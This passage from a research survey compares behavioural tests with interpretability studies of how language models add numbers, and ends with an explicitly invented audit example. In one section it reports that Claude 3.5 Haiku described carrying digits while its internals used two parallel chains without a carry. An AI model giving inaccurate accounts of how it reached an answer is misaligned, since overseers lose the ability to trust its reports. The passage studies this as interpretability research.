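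Models show the opposite preference on knowledge questions. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected questions on local topics in 31 languages and had people translate them into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher in the local language than in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24.2 points higher. Facts, like the invented ones about composers, seem easiest to retrieve in the form in which the model learned them. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because it required an exact match and the chat models often ignored the answer format, especially in English.

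### Reasoning forward and backward about programs

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, asked 13 models two questions about each of 445 short programs. The forward question was which lines run on a given input. The backward question was how to change the input so that a particular unused branch would run. Hasanov and colleagues argue that a model should get both right before we credit it with understanding how the program runs. Their scores allow a comparison with the product of the two separate scores:

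| Model and set of programs | Forward | Backward | Product | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, CruxEval | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Grok-4 Reasoning, CruxEval | 85.6% | 93.0% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | 50.0% | 69.0% | 34.5% | 41.0% |

In the first three rows, the joint score is almost exactly what independent failures would give. If a shared model of the program had caused success on both questions, the joint score should have been higher, and Claude's could have been as high as 83%. Even differences in difficulty between programs hardly affected the joint score, so the programs that were hard to trace forward were apparently not the ones that were hard to redirect. Only Gemini's joint score was clearly above the product of its two separate scores.

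This doesn't show that the models lack a procedure for running code. The two questions are related but not equivalent, since one requires listing every line exactly and the other requires finding one input that reaches a branch. A model could run programs correctly in its reasoning and still fail the first question by leaving out a line. The joint score is a stricter test than either score alone, but in these cases it adds little to the two separate scores.

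### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) directly examines what agreement between forms means inside three open Llama-3 models. The paper presents each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as a line of Python. All answers were below 1,000 so that each fit in one token. The 8-billion-parameter model got 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications right in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code. It must therefore have solved at least 31.6% of them in code but not in words.

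Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, separately for each format, and kept those that ranked high in all three. They then ran three experiments:

1. They replaced the activity of all other neurons in these layers with its average. With 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, addition and subtraction worked nearly as well as in the full model.
2. They replaced only the shared neurons' activity, and performance collapsed. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.
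3. They took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

The shared neurons were mostly of the types Nikankin and colleagues had found, such as neurons for answers in a certain range or with certain digits. A neuron's types in two different formats overlapped by 75% on average. So a bag of heuristics can answer a question in three forms, and a model that gives the same answer to all three may have no general rule for arithmetic.

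Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format arise from different activity in the same neurons, not from a separate mechanism. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation of the failures than for the claim that the formats share neurons. By the later layers, the successful run already contains the right answer, so copying it would repair the failed run wherever the error began. The model may have picked out the wrong numbers from the word problem and passed them to neurons that then worked normally. Naganna and colleagues did not search the earlier layers or the attention heads, which carry the numbers to the end of the prompt.

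A model can give the same answer to every form even if its internal state differs between them. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes models that solve problems whose answer doesn't depend on the order of presentation, although the models' internal representations do.

### Telling reading from solving

When a model answers two forms of a question differently, the tester should check whether it read both correctly. For a word problem, the tester can ask the model to write out the sum the problem describes and, separately, to solve that sum. If the model gets 70% right on the first task and 95% on the second, and the errors are independent, it should solve about 67% of the word problems. A score far below that would mean that misreading isn't the only problem.

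When the answers agree, the model may still have learned the two forms separately in training. Swapping the operands is therefore a weak test for short sums, since text contains both 47 + 38 and 38 + 47. Yan and colleagues used a harder test, with sums written in unfamiliar symbols, and models often gave different answers when the order of the numbers changed.

Jiang and Zhai tested models on invented words for relations. With invented comparatives, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% and gave matching answers to 87.6% of pairs. But corrected agreement on invented direction words was 0.03 or less for every model they tested, even though the prompt stated which word was the reverse of which. Agreement on familiar directions such as "left" and "right" may therefore depend on what models have learned about those words, not on a general rule for reversing a relation.

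Testing with invented words doesn't rule out a heuristic that works in both forms, such as looking only at one person's place in the line. To rule it out, the tester needs items on which the heuristic gives a wrong answer. In Jiang and Zhai's problems, these would be questions about two people in the middle of the line. Each of them is in front of one neighbor and behind another, so no single premise settles the question unless the two are next to each other.

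## Checking a behavioral verdict against the model's internals

A model may answer every form of a question consistently because it follows one rule or because one set of heuristics covers all the forms. Asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can examine how it computes its answers. Several groups have done this for addition, so addition is a good task for checking whether a verdict based on answers is correct.

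### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute network with 30 million units, called *features*, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features led to an answer, then suppressed or swapped some of them in the original model to check the trace.

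For "calc: 36+59=", they found two chains running in parallel:

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates one for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither chain carries a 1. The rough estimate replaces the carry and only has to fall within 5 of the right answer.

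When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it produces direct answers.

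The last-digit feature was also active in text that contains no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model is reusing one entry of a memorized table here, though a black-box tester might take such wide transfer as a sign of a general rule.

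The evidence for this account is narrow because the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published successful cases.

### Adding on several clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models place each number on clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, and also on a straight line. They call the combined shape a helix. To add, a model turns the hands of each clock:

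| Clock | 47 | 38 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 positions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 positions | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 positions | 47 | 38 | 85 |

This is the clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks after grokking, but with clock sizes that suit base 10. In their formula, the internal state for a number a is a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and, for each clock size T:

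cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Researchers tested a formula that approximates GPT-J's internal state for a number. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its state for that number with the formula's approximation for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points. Substituting the model's actual state for the right number raised the score by 8.34 points, while substituting an approximation from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

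They also worked out where each step happens in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the clock positions of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn the positions into an answer. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two numbers' clocks, so this central step remains a hypothesis.

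Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar division of labor in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, then converted the state after each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Blocks of neurons mainly used slow waves (clocks with many positions) to estimate the size of the sum, while attention layers mainly used fast waves to work out remainders, such as whether the sum was even. Removing the fast waves from the neuron blocks, or the slow ones from the attention layers, did not hurt performance.

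The fast waves came from ordinary training on text. The same network trained only on sums used only slow waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when it started with a pretrained model's number representations. This may explain why Hu and colleagues found no obvious hole in a pretrained Llama-2's base-9 sums until they replaced the digits with letters, since pretraining would not have given letters the wave representations it gave digits.

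Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computed 6 + 8 = 14 using circular representations suited to base 10, and later layers turned 14 into February. Its representations of the months also form a circle, so it might have added modulo 12 instead. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an ordinary sum, made it answer 14.

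The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, do much of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports four stages. The form of the sum becomes readable first, then the carries and the total, then the separate digits of the result, and finally the answer token. Yan takes this as support for step-by-step computation over memorization, but acknowledges that a probe can read information the model never uses. The carries and the total also both became fully readable by about layer 19, whereas column addition would need the carries before the total.

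### Why the same models get opposite descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama3-8B adds with a bag of heuristics and no algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that a close relative of that model uses one. Their findings are more alike than their conclusions:

| Study | How the model gets the rough size | How it gets the exact digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Neurons for ranges, such as 150 to 180 | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns |
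| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | A feature for sums near 92 | A feature for sums ending in 5 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | The line and the 100-position clock | Clocks with 2, 5 and 10 positions |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-2-XL | Slow waves | Fast waves |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Clocks with 20, 50 and 100 positions | Clocks with 2, 5 and 10 positions |

Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. A set of clocks that treats every pair of numbers the same way is a procedure, even if the neurons that carry it out are heuristics, such as one that responds to sums ending in 5. Sasaki and colleagues, who explained length comparisons by a bag of heuristics, write that their account is simpler and high-level and does not uniquely identify the computation underneath. Neither description is a general rule for addition, which would have to work for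 numbers of any length. The evidence for the clocks comes from sums whose answers fit in a single token.

The disagreement is partly about facts. If the clock account is complete, one periodic formula should describe all the important neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from such a formula and kept about 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs. The clocks explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behavior than of the other two models', and they think Llama probably uses additional methods. They also allow that the clocks may be one method in an ensemble. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found support the clock account for Llama, but only for one layer.

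Percentages of "explained" behavior are hard to compare across studies because they measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit that kept nearly all of Llama3-8B's performance, which locates the computation but doesn't explain how it works. They also matched most of its important neurons to a heuristic, but a neuron that matches a heuristic could also fit a periodic formula.

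The prompt can also affect which computation a study observes. Nikankin and colleagues gave GPT-J bare subtractions with numbers up to 300, and it got 9% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark put "Output ONLY a number." before each problem and had GPT-J subtract 23 from numbers below 100, and it got 89.6% right. The two studies probably did not observe the same computation, since GPT-J rarely subtracted correctly in Nikankin and colleagues' study.

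A prompt can also change the apparent method in stronger models. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), one formula for how errors build up with length fitted the addition scores of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but not those of Gemini Pro. When the prompt spelled out a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted all three. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro had been choosing different algorithms for different lengths. A tester who used only the second prompt would have reported that Gemini Pro follows one general rule with some random errors.

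### Which account predicts the errors

GPT-J got 19.5% of the two-digit sums wrong. More than half of the wrong answers were numbers, and of those, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was dropping carries, but sums with a carry from the units were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors. Dropped carries also can't explain the answers that were too high.

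The clocks predict these errors well. Suppose all four count equally, and each gives a candidate answer the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the right position. For 47 + 38, the scores are:

| Candidate | 2 positions | 5 positions | 10 positions | 100 positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
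| 87 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |

Answers off by 10 are the hardest to distinguish from the right one, because they differ from it only on the 100-position clock. The clocks alone don't explain why GPT-J's answers were more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its final scores were also biased toward smaller numbers.

However, the two chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail in the same way. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. A bag of heuristics with reliable last-digit neurons and weak range neurons would also make this kind of error. The errors are strong evidence against column addition with slips, but they don't favor any one of the other accounts.

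Structured errors don't by themselves show that a model follows a general rule. GPT-J's arithmetic errors are highly structured, but they come from combining an exact last digit with an imprecise estimate of the answer's size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that larger Qwen2.5 models made more structured errors on arithmetic and that their accuracy depended less on whether a problem appeared in a text corpus. It concludes that the models' reasoning becomes more algorithmic with size. The weaker dependence on the corpus is evidence against stored answers, but the structured errors could arise the way GPT-J's do.

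These accounts don't cover all the errors larger models make on long sums. Bie and colleagues traced most failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to either close carries or misaligned numbers. They also report that the misalignments often rose and fell periodically with length, possibly because of how the numbers split into tokens. Studying sums of two single-token numbers can't reveal this weakness, because there is nothing to misalign.

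### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. Some used the clock procedure. Others placed the numbers on the same kind of circle but then averaged the points for the two numbers being added, which gives a point inside the circle. The answer depends on which slice of the circle contains that point, hence the name "pizza".

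For a circle on which neighboring numbers are an angle w apart, the two methods give each candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the center. It is the same for every candidate, so both formulas rank the answers identically unless the factor is zero. But it makes the pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are. On an ordinary clock face, w is 30 degrees, and all of these sums come to 2 o'clock:

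| Sum | Distance between the inputs | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are opposite each other, so their average is the center of the circle and belongs to no slice. The pizza networks compensate by using several circles, each with different opposite pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

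"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes the two methods by the score a network gives the right answer. For each distance between the inputs, it measures how much this score varies, then divides the average by the score's variation over all inputs. A result near 0 means that the distance determines the score. The result was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. As a check, the paper compared both formulas with the pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation while the clock formula explained about 75%.

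This measure uses only inputs and output scores, so it is nearly a black-box test. Someone who sees only the answers can't apply it, but an interface that returns probabilities might show the same pattern, since lower scores should make the network less sure of its answer. The tester must also know the two formulas in advance, and Zhong and colleagues found the second one by studying the networks' internals.

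Whether the clock and pizza methods count as different depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks using either method carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. At that level the networks share one algorithm, which works much like combining "ends in 5" with "near 92".

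### How often the two verdicts agree

Five of these cases allow a comparison between what a tester would conclude from the answers and what researchers found inside:

| Model and task | Verdict from the answers | Finding inside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two-digit sums | Misjudged size, not dropped carries | Rough size and last digit on separate clocks | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, months | Trouble when the answer passes the end of the year | Often the right sum, converted into the wrong month | Yes |
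| Llama-3-8B, three-digit sums | Exact rule, since the first digit is right on at least 99% of every kind of sum | Range and digit-pattern neurons | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36 + 59 | Column addition, on the model's own account | Two parallel chains without a carry | No |
| Two networks, addition modulo 59 | The same method | Clock in one, pizza in the other | No |

The two verdicts that held up were based on where the errors fell, while the other three were based on correct answers or on the model's explanation. The five cases were chosen because someone had already studied them, so they can't show how often behavioral verdicts match a model's internals in general. The verdict on Llama-3-8B would also change with longer sums, since Baeumel and colleagues found that the model's accuracy dropped when a carry had to pass from one token to the next.

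### When a look inside is worth its cost

Kantamneni and Tegmark estimate that one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory could reproduce all their experiments in two days. Working out what to look for was harder and took them and earlier researchers much longer. A tester who only needs to know whether a model can add numbers below 100 should ask it all 10,000 sums instead of examining its internals.

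Examining a model's internals is worth the effort when two hypotheses predict the same answers on every input the tester can check but different answers on inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Llama-3.1-8B's errors on date questions come from the addition or from converting the sum into a month. Asking it "20 + 10 =" is an easy first step, but the model may not add in the same way when the question mentions October. Copying its internal state from the failed question into an ordinary sum tests the addition directly. Feucht and colleagues did this with questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and got the right sum in 63% of cases.

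The tester needs the parameters of the exact model, because the same account fit GPT-J and Llama to different degrees. The inspection should use the prompts that the model will receive, including ones on which it fails. Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted states only into sums that the models could answer, and the circuit search by Nikankin and colleagues had the same limit.

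## Deciding what the combined results establish

Without access to a model's parameters, a tester has only its answers to a limited number of questions. In the early 1980s, philosophers made two arguments about how little such answers can prove. Both apply to language models, although neither is about them.

### Addition and "quaddition"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, a handout for philosophy students, defines it like this:

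x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, so they support 5 as much as 125. Pointing to a general instruction such as "add each column and carry" doesn't help. The person learned what "carry" means from a finite number of examples, so the skeptic can give that word a strange meaning too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke's skeptic lets a person remember everything and know every fact about their own mind and behavior, and still finds no fact that makes addition the function they meant. More evidence would therefore not answer the skeptic. People testing a language model have an easier problem, because a model with fixed parameters will give some answer to 68 + 57, and they can ask for it. They are uncertain only about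 the sums that nobody has tried.

One version of the argument applies even with a complete record of answers. Kripke redefines quaddition so that it agrees with addition on every pair of numbers small enough for the person to add, and differs beyond that. If a model accepts at most a million tokens, quaddition could be defined to differ from addition only on numbers too long to fit, and none of the model's answers would show which function it follows. This undermines the claim that the model follows the rule for all numbers, but it has no practical effect, because no user can send such a sum.

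Barman and colleagues, who designed their tests on longer numbers with Kripke in mind, conclude that success on any finite set of test items does not establish that a model follows a rule, even if the items lie outside the training range. They also consider Kripke's answer, which is that a community keeps its speakers to a rule by correcting them. A model taking a benchmark gets no such correction, because its answers are only compared with a fixed list of past judgments. The community's practice determines which answers are right but does not show how the model produces them.

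Quirke and Barez found a network that computes a function matching addition almost everywhere. Its procedure fails on only about 1.35% of random five-digit sums, so with no other errors it would have a 26% chance (0.9865^100) of a perfect score on 100 of them.

### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same for each later sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether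 behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The same argument works for addition. A table of every sum up to some length gives the same answers as column addition within that range, so no question in the range can distinguish them. Longer sums would. Block answers a similar objection about conversations by pointing out that people can't converse forever either. A system that follows the rule for addition eventually runs out of memory, and a table could in principle cover every sum up to that point.

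*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right for conversation, it doesn't help detect a complete table of sums, which would give only correct answers.

### How much the replies achieve

The most familiar objection to Block is that his machine, which looks up its replies in a table of conversations, could not exist. He considers an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, so there would be 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. A tester is asking about a real model, so the size of the table matters.

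There are about 8 × 10^39 ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers. A model that stored one answer in each of ten trillion parameters would cover one pair in 8 × 10^26. One correct answer to a randomly chosen 20-digit sum is therefore enough to rule out a stored answer in practice. The tester has to choose the numbers at random, because a sum such as 10^19 + 10^19 may well appear in text.

This counting argument isn't purely behavioral, since it depends on the model's size, and it rules out only tables of whole sums. Block pointed out that programmers could shrink his machine by merging conversations that begin the same way, or by combining a smaller store with a "bag of tricks" like those in an early chatbot that picked out keywords and returned prepared responses. He thought such tricks could only postpone the explosion in size, but for addition they can avoid it, because a table of 200 entries,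 one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, is enough for column addition of any length. Counting therefore doesn't rule out any method that breaks a sum into parts, including heuristic ensembles and the rule itself.

Another reply appeals to simplicity. Addition is simpler than quaddition, and nothing in a model's training data singles out 57. Kripke rejects this reply to his skeptic because the skeptic has already granted all the evidence there could be. But testers have incomplete evidence, and simplicity can help them choose between hypotheses. They can reasonably treat the possibility that a model starts answering 5 at 57 as too improbable to test.

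But what is simple for people may not be simple for a network. Training favors some solutions over others, a tendency known as *inductive bias*. In the networks studied by Nanda and colleagues, weight decay favored the clock procedure over stored answers. Other biases favor methods that stop working at some length. Barman and colleagues note that transformers can in principle run any computable procedure, but this doesn't show that a trained one has learned the right procedure. Their Lucie-7B failed on most sums just beyond its longest training length. A tester can therefore ignore arbitrary departures from addition on grounds of simplicity, but not departures that a network's design or training makes likely. These are most likely just past the longest training length, where the split into tokens changes, and where a carry passes through many digits.

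The most useful reply for most users is that they don't need every number. Someone who adds invoices may need only sums of up to nine digits. If a tester draws n sums at random from that range and the model gets them all right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 300 randomly drawn sums without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. For 3,000 sums, the limit is about 0.1%. It holds whether the model uses a rule, an ensemble of heuristics or a lookup table, so the user doesn't need to know which. However, it applies to the average error rate on sums drawn the same way as the test sums. Invoices may contain many sums such as 4,995 + 2,005, where a carry passes through two columns that each add up to 9. Such sums are rare in a random test, so the error rate on the invoices could be much higher than the limit.

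### When answers carry no evidence at all

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the limit mathematically for experiments on networks. Suppose a tester wants to establish a claim about how network A works, using a procedure that makes false claims at most 5% of the time. The claim is false for network B, which works differently but gives the same answers as A with the same probabilities in every experiment available to the tester. The procedure therefore makes the claim equally often for both networks, however many experiments the tester runs. Because it can make the claim about B at most 5% of the time, it can make the claim about A at most 5% of the time, even though the claim is true of A.

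One example is a pair of networks, each with four on-off units. In one network, every unit reads the other three, so signals can loop. The other is a one-way chain. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever states the other units started in. But *integrated information*, a measure of how much a system loses when it is cut into parts, is 0.28 bits for the looping network and zero for the chain.

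The result depends on what the experimenter can observe. The outputs match after two steps but not after one or three, and recording one unit inside the network would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Someone testing a language model is often in a better position than the proof assumes, because a general rule and an ensemble of heuristics usually give different answers to some question. The proof applies when they give the same answer to every question, in which case each answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

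For any network with loops and any chosen number of steps, a network without loops can give the same outputs after that many steps. One way to build it is to make a copy of every unit for the starting state and another for each step, so four units running for 20 steps become 84. Similarly, if an addition procedure repeats the same step for each column, another procedure could give the same answers for up to 20 columns by having a separate step written out for each, with none for the 21st. A tester who used only sums of up to 20 columns could not tell from the answers which procedure produced them.

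The same paper, by He and colleagues, reports that trained networks with equal accuracy can rely on different numbers of components. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six internal units, to read six binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the odd-or-even information, the researchers let a network read part of a sequence, replaced the activity of some units with their activity on another sequence, and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly. They then found the size of the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

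They also tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting values. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The table shows how often the answer changed as expected when the researchers replaced the output of the best set of attention heads, and how many heads each model needed to pass two thresholds:

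| Model | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

Circuits of different sizes can apply the same rule, so a size difference alone doesn't show that one model follows a rule and another uses heuristics. Keeping track of odd and even requires remembering one fact, which a network can spread over two, three or four units. The measured size also depends on the threshold. All five seed models need two heads at 90%, but at 95% two of them need a third. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training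 and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. The clock and pizza networks are better evidence that networks can give the same answers by different methods, because researchers identified the two formulas.

### Why failures and successes count differently

One wrong answer shows that a model doesn't get every sum right, but no number of right answers can show that it does. Claims about circuits have a similar asymmetry. In tests on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He et al. needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some small set of attention heads was sufficient, because one working set proves the claim. They needed about 1,000 to show that no single head was sufficient, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair.

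A wrong answer counts against an exact rule only once the tester has excluded performance limits, such as a misread number or an output limit that was too low. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has the rule to apply it to longer inputs or to get worse gradually, because of limits such as memory and precision. A sudden drop in accuracy would then be evidence against a rule, but the drops that Hou and colleagues found in simple letter replacement suggest that performance limits can also cause sudden drops.

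If a failure remains after these checks, the model isn't following an exact rule in that format when it answers directly, though it could still be following a rule with some random errors.

A correct answer counts only against hypotheses that predicted a wrong one. For example, repeated correct answers to sums like 147 + 255 count against the hypothesis that the model looks only one column ahead for carries, because the tens digits add to 9 and carry only if the units do. However many tests the model passes, some set of heuristics would also have passed them. Confidence that the model follows a general rule should therefore depend on which specific alternatives the tests have ruled out and how plausible the remaining ones are.

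### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to use a model to add amounts of up to twelve digits, and asks a tester whether the model adds by a rule. The model and all the results below are invented. The model runs with reasoning switched off and no tools, and the tester confirms that no response used any reasoning tokens.

The tester starts with the cheapest tests that could eliminate a hypothesis, and leaves the hardest comparison, between a heuristic ensemble and a noisy rule-follower, until the end. For k correct answers out of n, a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is:

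(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

**Ordinary sums.** The model gets 470 of 500 random eight-digit sums right (94.0%, interval 91.6% to 95.8%). There are 8.1 × 10^15 pairs of eight-digit numbers, so even ten trillion stored answers would cover only 0.12% of them. A model that only looked up stored answers would get about 0.6 of the 500 sums right on average, so the tester drops the hypothesis that the model does this.

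The tester asks the model each of the 30 failed sums five more times with double the output limit, and separately asks it to copy the two numbers in each sum. The model copies the numbers correctly every time but still fails 23 of the sums on every attempt. The tester therefore also rejects the exact rule as an explanation.

The tester now gives the ensemble and the noisy rule-follower even odds and chooses three tests. Before running them, the tester writes down the result each test should produce if the model uses an ensemble, and estimates that this result has a probability of 0.8 for an ensemble and 0.2 for a noisy rule-follower. If the model's per-digit error rate on eight-digit sums stayed constant, its accuracy on twelve-digit sums would be 91% (0.94^1.5).

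| Test | Items | Result expected from an ensemble | Observed | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare four-digit numbers of similar size | 300 sums of each | A gap of at least 5 points | 98.0% and 87.0%, a gap of 11 points | 7 to 15 points | 4 |
| Twelve-digit sums | 300 | Accuracy at least 10 points below 91% | 204 right, or 68.0% | 62.5% to 73.0% | 4 |
| Errors on new twelve-digit sums | 300, with 104 errors | Most errors larger than one missed or extra carry | 66 of 104, or 63.5% | 53.9% to 72.1% | 4 |

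The tester classifies the errors by subtracting the right answer from the model's answer. If the model missed one carry or added an extra one, the two answers differ by a power of ten, such as 1,000.

If the three results are independent under each hypothesis, the tester can multiply the ratios:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The odds are then 64 to 1 in favor of an ensemble, which is a probability of 98.5%.

**A shared cause.** The tester then checks how the model splits numbers into tokens. It has a single token for common four-digit numbers such as 1998, but it splits 2083 into "208" and "3", and it breaks long numbers at irregular places. The digits of rare and long numbers therefore don't line up, which could produce all three results even in a model that knows the rule. If it did, the second and third results were bound to follow from the first, and the three together have these probabilities:

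ensemble: 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8

noisy rule-follower: 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2

The ratio is 4, not 64. If uneven tokens would hurt a rule-follower as often as an ensemble of heuristics, even 4 is too high, and the results provide almost no evidence for either.

The tester doesn't need to be sure of the shared cause for it to matter. If it has a probability of only 10% under either hypothesis, the three results have these probabilities:

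ensemble: 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.541

noisy rule-follower: 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.027

The ratio falls from 64 to about 20. At a probability of 50%, it falls to about 6.

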